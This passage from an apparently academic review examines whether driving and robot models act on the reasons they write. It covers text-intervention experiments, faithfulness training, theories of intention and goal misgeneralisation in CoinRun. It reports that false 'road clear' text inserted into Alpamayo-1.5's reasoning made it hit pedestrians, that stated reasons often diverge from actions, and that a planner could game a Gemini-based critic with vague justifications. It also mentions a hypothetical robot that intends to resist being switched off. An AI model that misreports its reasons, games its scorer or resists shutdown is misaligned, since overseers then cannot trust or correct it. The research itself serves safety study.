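| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

For the Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the side on which the path ended no better than chance. But the examples that Manalu and colleagues print for Alpamayo-1.5 are nudges, small shifts to get past an obstacle, and the endpoint is a poor measure of those. On a bend of radius R, a car that stays in its lane ends up about x²/2R to one side after travelling x metres, which is 9 metres after travelling 60 metres on a bend with a radius of 200 metres. A nudge within the lane might be half a metre, so a car could nudge left on a right-hand bend and still finish far to the right. It may also have returned to the middle of its lane by the end of the path. Foutter and colleagues likewise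 warn in their instructions for labelling data that a sideways offset on a curving road is not by itself evidence of a manoeuvre.

The tiny gap between the medians is harder to dismiss, because left-hand and right-hand bends should roughly cancel out over many scenes. But a half-metre difference could easily go unnoticed among 155 endpoints spread over many metres. It would be fairer to measure the distance from the centre of the lane, or to reverse the sentence in one scene and see which way the path moves.

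AutoVLA's large gap suggests that its statements were mostly about turns, for which the endpoint is a reasonable test. Its statements matched its path better than any other model's did, but this is weak evidence that it acts on its reasons, because swapping in another scene's decision hardly moved its path. Another model's path depended more on the content of its statements. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which may determine both what it writes and where it goes.

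Speed is easier to test than direction, because bends in the road do not distort it. On an empty road in CARLA, Nguyen and colleagues gave Alpamayo-1.5 text about a car ahead, and it planned to travel 0.391 metres less over the next two seconds. Text about a pedestrian had a similar effect, and text about accelerating added 0.083 metres. When they supplied the text about a car continuously, Alpamayo-1.5 had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds. Reinserting the model's own text changed nothing, so the procedure did not cause the braking. These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because Alpamayo-1.5 learned from real driving and may perceive simulated images less well.

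By contrast, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report in *CausalDriveBench* that Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change when they gave it rationales for incompatible manoeuvres. This shows that the text can fail to affect the path, but they tested only one scene, so it does not show how often this happens.

### When the text contradicts the cameras

Many of these edits make the text false. Suppose Alpamayo-1.5 detects a pedestrian on a crossing, but its text is edited to say that the way is clear. The car should still stop, yet stopping counts as evidence that its actions depend only weakly on its reasoning.

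Nguyen and colleagues tested this by placing real obstacles in the simulated road and continuously inserting text that falsely described the road as clear. Without this text, Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. The researchers suggest that text overrides vision only when an obstacle is not very conspicuous. They also suggest that faithfulness trades off against robustness, since a car that acts on its stated reasons will also do so when those reasons are mistaken.

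Weak dependence on the text in such tests may therefore be sensible. It is also ambiguous, since a car may ignore a false sentence because the camera input outweighs it or because the car ignores all sentences. Correcting a false sentence avoids this ambiguity because the new text agrees with the camera input. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a scene in which Alpamayo-1.5 was about to turn left at a yellow arrow, but its text cited the green light for traffic going straight on. When they substituted text about the arrow, the car slowed to a stop, and the error of its best predicted path fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02.

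They then did this on a larger scale with a second network that estimates, word by word, whether the reasoning will turn out correct, and steers the model towards better wording. Another AI model compared the texts with the images and rated 90.0% of them correct, up from 75.9%. Over 888 simulated drives, the collision rate fell slightly, from 16.22% to 15.32%, which was not statistically significant. In the 300 hardest drives, it fell from 15.33% to 10.67%, a statistically significant drop.

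The hard drives were those in which the unmodified model had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. This choice somewhat favours the new method, because a model's worst runs tend to look better on a second attempt whatever is changed. But when the researchers picked the best of four complete texts instead of steering the wording, collisions on the same drives stayed at 15.33%. The improvement is therefore moderately good evidence that the content of the text affects how Alpamayo-1.5 drives.

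The same method did not improve task success for DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. The model's statements about whether the arm was holding an object went from 69.3% to 90.2% correct, but task success stayed at about 78%. When the unmodified model's text announced a grasp or a release, the gripper moved accordingly in only 9.0% of cases. It moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. Some of the inaction may be appropriate, since the gripper should not close while the arm is still approaching a cup. The opposite movements are harder to explain. In a separate test of 100 episodes, the arm succeeded in 86 with its own text, 89 with correct text, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no text. These differences are too small to be significant.

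Yet DeepThinkVLA does use its text in some situations. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested it on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene alone does not identify the task. Swapping an item named in the instruction lowered the success rate. Inserting the reasoning that the model had written for the correct instruction then recovered 47.8 percentage points of the loss. The text seems to matter when it supplies information that the cameras cannot, such as the goal. A false sentence about whether the gripper is holding a cup may do little harm, because the cameras can show that.

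### Whether the reasons come from the scene

Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had given as the reason for its action, along with the object's shadows and reflections, from every camera frame and ran the model again. They did this for 425 combinations of model and scene, using AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. The new explanations never mentioned the erased object, so these models were not simply repeating familiar reasons.

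The path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. Text that had no effect on the driving could also stop mentioning a truck that was no longer in the scene. Erasing an object therefore tests whether the text tracks the scene, but only a matching change in the path suggests that the object was a reason for the manoeuvre.

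Some models describe the scene less accurately. Nguyen and colleagues found that when a pedestrian was in the lane more than 20 metres ahead, 71.8% of ORION's texts mentioned something that was not there, compared with 19.4% of Alpamayo-1.5's. ORION was trained to drive in this simulator, so unfamiliar images do not explain its errors.

A stated reason can also be true but irrelevant, as when a model cites a plainly visible parked car that has no bearing on what the driver should do. Chembu and colleagues wrote 7,285 questions to test whether models can distinguish objects affecting the car now, objects that might soon affect it, and distractors. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, while guessing would give 45.8%. Driving models tended to treat conspicuous distractors as causes. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, perhaps partly because of its answer format, since unreadable answers counted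 as wrong. Across the models, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to the accuracy of their paths, but this comparison cannot show whether any particular model acts on what it writes.

### Training for faithfulness

If ordinary training leaves an agent's reasons and actions loosely connected, developers can try rewarding it for acting in line with the reasons it states. Foutter and colleagues first compared two versions of Alpamayo, from before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 scenes. The driving paths often improved even when the stated reasons stayed the same or got worse.

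They then trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to estimate the probability that each of their five pairs is consistent. Its training data were 40,000 records that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had labelled, some with deliberate contradictions. A new planner received this reward, along with a term for correctly formatted output:

reward = −(path error) + Σ log(probability that the pair is consistent)

The logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so one clear contradiction can outweigh four good pairs. The researchers trained the planner on scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

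| What training rewarded | Path error | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (starting point) | 6.117 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate paths | 4.169 m | 43.4% |
| Similarity to reference reasoning and paths | 4.282 m | 57.5% |
| Accurate paths and consistency | 4.324 m | 61.4% |

Rewarding consistency added 18 percentage points over rewarding accurate paths alone, but made the paths about 4% less accurate. It beat the next best method by only 4 points.

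Foutter and colleagues expected training for faithfulness to help most in rare situations, so they used Gemini to paint hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists into 66 scenes. Their planner produced text and a path that fitted both the hazard and each other in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. The trained planner's path responded properly to the hazard in about 21 scenes and its text in about 12. Even after this training, the planner often avoided a hazard without giving it as the reason.

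The critic is also a questionable measure of success. Gemini labelled the critic's training data and then scored the finished planners, so part of the gain may come from learning what Gemini scores highly. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the examples where there was a majority, but the annotators often disagreed about whether a description fitted the image. The critic was least accurate on the pairs that involve the scene, and on those pairs the planner trained with it did worse than the one rewarded for similarity to reference reasoning. Under its instructions, Gemini also counts a vague justification as consistent with any path, because the justification makes no claim that the path could contradict. A planner could therefore raise its score by giving vaguer justifications.

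Without changing the model's training, *Do What You Say* (2025) generates several possible actions for a robot and selects one whose predicted outcome matches the written plan. The plan therefore influences what the robot does, at least when the candidates differ. However, an inaccurate prediction could produce a false match, and a plan based on a misread scene would still lead to the wrong action.

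Some evidence suggests that training can make the path depend on the text. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more strongly than Alpamayo-R1 to changes in the text's content, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between text and action. But they also report that the newer model has a stronger backbone and more training data, whereas Manalu and colleagues describe the two models as differing only in the final stage of training. The cause of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

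Foutter and colleagues trained one planner with a reward based on interventions. The reward was higher when the planner's path was more likely given its own text than given text for a different manoeuvre. This planner's consistency was 43.9%, only slightly above the 43.4% for a planner rewarded only for accurate paths. They compared the planners on consistency, so the result does not show whether the intervention-based reward made the path depend more on the text. Testing that would require replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right" in each planner's text, at a junction where both are possible, and checking which cars turn.

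## What it means for an artificial agent to have a reason or an intention

In the earlier example, a car brakes because of a shadow just as a child steps out from behind a van. The shadow caused the braking, but the child justified it. Someone who had read the car's log might add that the car braked because it took the shadow for a pedestrian. This is a claim about the reason for which the car acted, meaning the consideration that counted in favour of braking from the car's point of view and led it to brake.

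A reason can explain an action without justifying it, as when a car brakes because it mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian. A reason is also more than a cause, since a blown fuse can stop a car but we wouldn't call the fuse the car's reason for stopping. Acting for a reason seems to require a belief about how things are, a goal, and an action that results from both. Philosophers disagree about whether a trained network can have beliefs and goals, and about what would settle the question.

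### Goals, intentions and side effects

A delivery robot that has to take a parcel to a third-floor flat has a goal, which is a state where the parcel is at the door. It could use the lift or a long ramp, and when it settles on the lift, taking the lift becomes its intention. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, in which a desire is for a state the agent prefers, while an intention commits the agent to a course of action. A robot with this intention stops comparing routes at every moment and considers only options that fit with taking the lift. The AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention as "choice with commitment". In their account, agents also keep track of whether their attempts are succeeding, according to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

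The robot may predict that a resident in the lobby will have to wait for the lift, but it need not intend this side effect. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) describes how a logic wrongly treats the delay as intended if it assumes that agents intend everything they believe will follow from what they intend. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) gives a more practical test, which is whether the agent would regard its action as a failure if the effect did not occur. By this test, the robot intends to move the parcel out of the lobby but does not intend the delay, because the delivery would still succeed if nobody had to wait.

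The law sometimes treats side effects as intended. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, distinguish direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome, from indirect intent, which also covers almost certain side effects. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance indirectly intends the deaths on board. AI researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention. A leading textbook on multi-agent systems calls the attempt to formulate one "the road to hell", according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025).

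### Beliefs and goals as tools for prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a machine will do. We can work from the physics of its parts (the physical stance), from what its parts are designed to do (the design stance), or from what it should do given its beliefs and goals, assuming it is rational (the *intentional stance*). We can predict a chess program from the intentional stance by listing its 20 or 30 legal moves, ranking them by how well they serve the goal of winning, and expecting one of the top four. Calculating the flow of electrons through the computer would be more accurate but far too slow. For Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is an intentional system, and no further fact about its insides, such as what its beliefs are made of, is needed.

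Attributing a goal to an agent does not always predict its behaviour. Assuming that the robot arm wanted the soup in the basket correctly predicted what it would do in every familiar scene, but not what it did when the basket had moved five centimetres.

*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) uses Dennett's intentional stance to argue that explanations by beliefs and goals are often enough for judging whether a machine's decision was justified. One premise is that a machine that takes over a person's job should by default meet the standards we apply to the person, and we rarely ask human officials to explain more than their beliefs and aims. Human brains are also at least as hard to explain in full as neural networks.

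The other premises are about usefulness, and the first is that an explanation should be brief. If a council bans tall buildings, residents would learn less from scans of the councillors' brains than from the two or three considerations that swayed the majority. An explanation should also let people predict what the system will do with other inputs, because that is how they can check that the factors it names really influenced the decision. Zerilli argues that explanations of machine decisions can meet both conditions. Suppose a network that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending has learned to rate people as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10, or if they have a long record or have behaved badly. Anyone who knows these "beliefs" can predict a low score for a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender whose offence scores 7.

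According to Zerilli, an intentional explanation lets someone with the relevant expertise assess a decision, which may turn out to be unjustified. For example, researchers found that a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the pictures. The explanation "it believed that snow indicates a wolf" is short, predicts the network's mistakes, and gives a reader enough to reject the reason as a bad one.

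Zerilli also lists cases that need a deeper explanation:

- The intentional explanation does not predict reliably.
- The system is so simple that it hardly makes decisions at all. Full explanations of such systems are usually available anyway.
- The system relies on a correlation that nobody can interpret, so knowing its reason does not help anyone judge it.
- Engineers need to repair or improve the system.

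The last exception covers most of what crash investigators do. The argument is also about tools that make predictions from labelled data, and Zerilli assumes that these have no hidden motives. A risk-scoring tool has only the trivial goal of assigning a score, but the goal of an agent trained by reward or imitation is often in doubt.

Accurate prediction is a weaker check on an explanation than Zerilli suggests. "It wants to return the ball and believes the ball is at this height" would have predicted the moves of the Pong agents that were following the opponent's paddle, because the paddle and the ball are almost always at the same height. Zerilli also asks for accurate predictions on unfamiliar inputs, which would expose the mistake, but only if someone thinks of hiding the opponent. The risk-scoring case has a similar problem. If a tool uses criminal history and age, an explanation based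 on race may predict its scores well because the three are correlated. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable. That may be reasonable for a prisoner who wants to challenge a pattern of scores, but the explanation would mislead an engineer who wants to change the pattern.

### Reasons that people hold themselves to

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) argues against the parity premise. Defenders of the premise point out that people are often wrong about why they made a decision. In one well-known experiment, participants looked at pictures of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other picture and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

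Peters replies that this leaves out the effect on later choices. When participants in a follow-up chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In another study, people rated a political statement, and the researchers misled some of them about which side they had taken. The resulting change of attitude was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it. Peters concludes that giving a reason is partly a commitment. A recruiter who rejects an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone equally inexperienced can expect criticism, and most people try to avoid this by acting on the reasons they have given. A reason that was false at first can therefore become a real cause of later decisions.

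Peters discusses explanation systems that are separate programs, which describe a network's decisions afterwards and have no influence on it. Suppose such a program reports that a network predicted reoffending because of a person's age, when the network had used ethnicity. The report remains false for every later case until a programmer notices. Peters also warns that listeners may trust such explanations too much, because they are used to people who try to act according to the reasons they give.

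The claim is only that human reasons are *sometimes* more informative than a machine's. Peters knows of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions, and people often fail to do what they said they would.

Driving models that write a reason before they act fit the argument less well, because the text can affect the path, as it sometimes did with Alpamayo-1.5. But the text accompanies a plan for only the next few seconds. The recruiter has to stand by a reason when the next applicant arrives, whereas a driving model may write a reason for the next truck regardless of what it wrote for the last one. Training for consistency across similar scenes might make the model more like the recruiter, though the developers would then be the ones regulating it.

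### States that make a difference

Many people find it too easy to count as having beliefs on Dennett's view, because it seems to leave them in the eye of the beholder. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps the intentional stance but treats its success as evidence for real states inside the system. List compares this to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not what the ability consists in. For an agent to control its actions, its beliefs and goals must also be "difference-making causes" of them. This requires two things to be true of a state and an action:

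- without the state, the agent would not have acted in that way
- with the state, the agent would also act in that way in other, similar circumstances

This is close to the distinction between information that is encoded and information that is used. Suppose the braking car had a state that represented a pedestrian ahead. If removing that state would have prevented the braking, and the state leads to braking in similar scenes, it is a good candidate for the car's reason. π0.5 is a less clear case, because its attention could follow a moved object while its arm went to the object's old location. Even if the attention reflects a belief about where the object is, that belief often fails List's second condition.

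List gives several arguments for treating some AI systems as intentional agents. Describing a system as an algorithm does not rule out describing it as an agent, just as facts about neurons do not show that people lack intentions. Accurate internal representations of the world are useful for many tasks, so training may produce them even when that is not its goal. List considers it largely an experimental question whether a given system has such representations, and leaves open whether any current system meets all the conditions for intentional agency.

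*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* attributes a form of intention to agents that learn which actions lead to reward without learning to predict what those actions will do. It uses the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, by which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A reward for the outcome could stand in for wanting it, and training makes the actions that led to it more likely. Belief is harder to attribute, because after training such an agent may have only a tendency to act, or an estimate of total reward that does not identify the outcome. The paper concedes that this may be "stretching belief too far". The definition would be even harder to apply to a robot trained purely by imitation, which never received a reward.

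*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review that deals mainly with language models, concludes that there is no strong evidence of genuine intentionality in current AI. People readily see intentions where there are none. In a classic experiment, viewers described moving triangles and circles as chasing and fleeing from one another. A more capable system might just produce a more convincing illusion of intention. Freire and colleagues treat the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like.

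Freire and colleagues also discuss evidence that favours List. A network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, and changing this representation changed the moves it predicted. They accept such findings but deny that they establish knowledge or understanding in the human sense. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much the words "belief" and "intention" should imply. An engineer who wants to know why a car braked does not need to settle this, because List's two conditions are enough to distinguish a state the car acted on from one that an observer merely read into its behaviour.

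### Working out which outcomes an agent intended

Even when a system has states that drive its actions, it may be unclear which results it intended. Ward and colleagues propose a definition of intention. Informally, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to bring about that outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If the insurance money were guaranteed, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the destruction of the car were guaranteed, he would still want to start it, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

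The formal version describes the agent's beliefs as a causal model, which specifies how each thing depends on others, with a utility that measures how good the result is for the agent. Let π be the policy the agent follows. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes O if there is an alternative policy π̂ and a set of outcomes Y, containing O, such that

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ when Y is fixed as it would be under π

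and no smaller set than Y satisfies this. The last requirement keeps side effects out.

With invented numbers for the delivery robot, delivering the parcel is worth 10. Subtracting 1 for the energy the lift uses makes taking the lift worth 9. Staying in the lobby uses no energy but leaves the parcel undelivered, so it is worth 0.

| Guaranteed even if the robot stays | Value of staying | At least 9? |
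|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The resident waits | 0 | No |
| The parcel arrives | 10 | Yes |
| Both | 10 | Yes |

If the parcel's arrival were guaranteed, staying would be as good as taking the lift, so the robot intended the parcel to arrive. The resident's wait is a side effect because it appears only in a set of outcomes that would work just as well without it. It would still be a side effect if the robot lost 2 points for making people wait, because taking the lift would then be worth 7, while staying with the wait guaranteed would be worth −2.

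The definition also counts the means to an end as intended. If someone were certain to carry the robot to the third floor, it could deliver the parcel without taking the lift, so it intended to reach that floor. Similarly, Ward and colleagues' imaginary coffee-fetching robot intends to get the beans, operate the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished.

The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intended an outcome. For example, a video app might benefit whenever its user keeps watching, even if the user has fallen asleep with the app on. The app may intend to keep a user who is awake watching, but not one who is asleep, because a sleeping user would "watch" whatever it showed.

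The result depends on which alternatives the analyst allows. Suppose the robot's only other option is the ramp, which also delivers the parcel but has an energy penalty of 4, for a total value of 6. Guaranteeing delivery doesn't change the ramp's value, because the ramp delivers the parcel anyway. Fixing the energy penalty at 1 raises the ramp's value to 9, the same as the lift's. So, compared with the ramp, the robot intended to save energy by taking the lift. This seems right, since "Why did you take the lift?" can mean "instead of staying here" or "instead of the ramp".

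The causal model and the utility are stipulated in this example, but finding them in a trained network is a harder problem. The agent may have ended up pursuing something other than the reward used in training. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far systems such as language models use a causal model in the way the definition assumes. They also offer a version of the definition that relies only on how behaviour changes when an outcome is guaranteed.

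### Agents whose goals are written down

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents remove much of this uncertainty, because their programs store beliefs, goals and plans as data that a person can read. Beliefs are the agent's information, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Programmers usually write the plans in advance and specify when each one applies.

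Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how such an agent can explain an action. Its goals and plans form a tree with goals at the top, ways of achieving them below, and single actions at the bottom. One agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, better coffee from a colleague called Ann if she is in her office, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. To answer "Why did you get your own card?", a program works through the tree:

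1. It collects the goals above the action. The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
2. It collects the beliefs that made the action possible or ruled out alternatives. The agent's own card was available, so there was a staff card to use, and Ann was not in her office.
3. Wherever another option was open, it adds a preference. The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

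The full explanation has six items. People usually want to know why an agent did one thing instead of another, so Winikoff's method can give a contrastive explanation, which drops everything the two options share. To explain why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the agent needs only two items, that its own card was available and that it preferred to use it. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, full explanations could become very long, while the typical length of contrastive ones levelled off.

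The goals and beliefs in these explanations are the ones the program used to choose, so the explanations are faithful on those points. The basic method, however, infers preferences from the choice itself. If the agent chose kitchen coffee when the shop was also an option, the program infers that it preferred kitchen coffee. This adds little to what the questioner already knew, unless the designers also record what the agent values about each option.

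Winikoff tested the explanations on people recruited online and kept 104 of 161 responses after checks for attention and consistency. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. With contrastive explanations, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. This was significantly higher than with full explanations, where both medians were close to 3. With no explanation, the medians were 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from those of either other group. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given none.

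Participants favoured the shorter, contrastive explanations in two scenarios and the full ones in two others. In one scenario where they favoured the full explanation, the contrastive one covered why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants may have had a different alternative in mind. The study shows that access to an agent's actual goals and beliefs need not make people trust it more. The explanations may still have been useful, because the study measured trust and opinions, not whether people could predict the systems or notice their mistakes.

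### When the beliefs come from a network

Hand-written plans cannot interpret camera images, so a robot that relies on them still needs learned perception. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose that a BDI agent make the high-level decisions while learned networks do narrower jobs, such as classifying camera images. All the system's information also goes to the part that contains the agent and a program called the Explainer, so that the Explainer can use it later. They illustrate the design with the example of a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store, but they have not built the system.

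Suppose the rover sets off for waypoint B, detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. When an operator asks why, the Explainer can report the rule against collisions and the agent's belief that there was an obstacle, and show the camera image. An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to a certain spot. The Explainer would have the agent try out the instruction without moving, then report that the spot is too close to a storage drum.

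This design also makes it possible to prove things about the agent's decisions. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, do not try to prove that nothing bad will ever happen, which would require a model of the whole environment. They prove a more limited claim about what the agent believes:

- the usual aim: always, not bad
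- their aim: always, the agent believes "not bad"

A program checks this for every combination of information the agent could receive, so it can establish that the rover will never knowingly choose to drive into a drum. Dennis and colleagues say that the guarantee covers the agent's decisions, not their effects in the world. If the rover's vision network misses a drum, the rover can hit it without violating the guarantee.

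Even if nobody can explain the network that supplies the beliefs, this design helps engineers locate faults. Suppose the rover detours around a shadow. The record shows that it believed there was an obstacle and that the detour followed from that belief, so engineers know to examine the vision network and can leave the plans alone. The NTSB could use Uber's labels in much the same way. If the belief had been true and the detour foolish, the fault would have been in the plans. With a single network from camera to wheels, engineers can't separate these two kinds of fault.

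The network's own errors remain unexplained, and some of them are hard to find in the record. A false belief appears there, but when the network misses something, no belief is recorded, so an explanation that lists the agent's beliefs will omit it. The plans also don't explain how a learned skill carries out an order. If a BDI agent instructed a VLA to put a can of soup in the basket, the record would show why the arm started moving, but not why the can ended up on the floor.

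It can also be unclear what the agent's beliefs are about. "Obstacle" is the name an engineer gave to one of the network's outputs. If the network has learned to respond to dark patches on the floor, which were nearly always obstacles in its training images, then "the rover turned because it believed there was an obstacle" describes the program correctly but may still misdescribe what the rover was responding to. Using a readable agent to choose actions makes the step from belief to action clear, but what the belief is about still depends on the network, and the same experiments as before are needed to find out.

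## What can show an agent's intention, and what cannot

Anyone can look up the goals of a BDI agent in its program. With a trained network, people usually infer the goal from behaviour. For example, they conclude that a robot wanted to charge because it went to the charger. This inference always relies on something besides the behaviour, no matter how much behaviour people have watched.

### Every goal fits

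Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions:

policy = planner(reward)

The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly does not know the planner or the reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy.

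Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left to a charger or right to a shelf of parcels, and it turns left. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for charger | Reward for shelf | Robot turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Left |
| Turns left whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Left |

In the first row, the robot wants to charge. In the second, it wants to avoid the charger but always chooses the worst action for doing so, and in the third, it wants nothing.

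If we swap the charger and the shelf and the robot now turns right, we can rule out that it turns left whatever the rewards, but not that it heads for the charger whatever the rewards. Neither this test nor any later one can rule out that the robot is bad at getting what it wants, because an incompetent robot that always takes the lower reward makes the same moves as a competent robot with the opposite rewards.

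More observation can solve a milder version of this problem. Observers who know that an agent acts optimally may still confuse two goals that lead to the same actions, but they can tell the goals apart by watching the agent in enough different environments. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this may not work if observers also don't know how rational the agent is.

When many theories fit the evidence, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. A goal and its opposite come out about equally simple, because changing "higher" to "lower" and reversing the signs of the rewards adds almost nothing to the program. The pair with no goal is close to the shortest possible, since any pair that yields the policy must contain enough information to specify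 it. A pair that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else is also close to the shortest possible. These results assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language that abbreviates the right answer to a single character.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for humans, the pair a sensible person would choose is more complex than these degenerate ones, because human biases are many and hard to quantify. This is less convincing for a small trained agent, which may have a simple goal and simple faults. But the tie between a goal and its opposite applies to any agent.

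### The assumptions that do the work

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this agreement depends on shared "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No amount of observation can supply these assumptions.

For the robot at the junction, assuming competence is enough to rule out the second row. Many methods for inferring goals assume a noisy kind of competence:

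P(action) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action), with β above zero

With a positive β, an agent is more likely to choose better actions, though it can still make mistakes. A negative β would describe a robot that is bad at achieving its goal, so the researcher chooses between a goal and its opposite by fixing the sign of β in advance. Assuming a positive β can also mislead, because the method may treat a mistake the agent repeats as a preference.

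A trained agent's history gives some independent support for assuming it is competent. Engineers know what reward or demonstrations they used, and a policy that earned high rewards in training was at least good at earning them there. But this evidence covers only the situations that occurred in training. If several goals would have led to the same actions in those situations, the evidence doesn't show which goal the agent acquired.

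An intervention can show which of several possible goals an agent is pursuing, provided the agent is competent. A robot might turn left into a corner to charge its battery, or because it tends to wait there. An engineer could charge the battery fully and see whether the robot still turns left. This is close to the test in Ward and colleagues' definition of intention. But a robot with a faulty battery reading would turn left to charge even when the battery was full, so the test works only if the robot perceives what the engineer changed.

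### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in settings where two goals coincided, then tested them where the goals differed. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. An agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

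In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal, whereas an agent with a capability failure stops doing anything sensible.

The agent's score alone can hide a failure to pursue the coin. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that chose at random among moves and jumps to the right ran into the coin in 55.50%. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have had some influence.

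Langosco and colleagues found that the agent generalised much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity without giving the agent any reward in the new levels. Their method, a proprietary product of the company Aligned AI, compared images from the old and new levels and produced two possible reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end. A person then picked the right one. After further training on that reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, with no human choice, did so in 65.42%. Part of the gain may come from extra practice on the new levels, but the person's choice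 also supplied information that the original training levels lacked.

### Wrong goal, wrong perception or no goal

The agent that ran past the coin may not have been pursuing it. Or it may have been pursuing the coin, failed to recognise it away from the wall, and headed for where coins had always been. It may also have had no goal in any useful sense, only reactions such as running right and jumping at obstacles. Langosco and colleagues mention an agent that "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", but they count this as goal misgeneralisation too.

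Two follow-up experiments narrow the possibilities. In one, the end wall was permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

The other experiment concerned the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward during training. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor, the part that chooses the moves, kept going right. The critic's estimates and the actor's moves therefore suggest different goals for the agent, and neither suggests that the goal is the coin.

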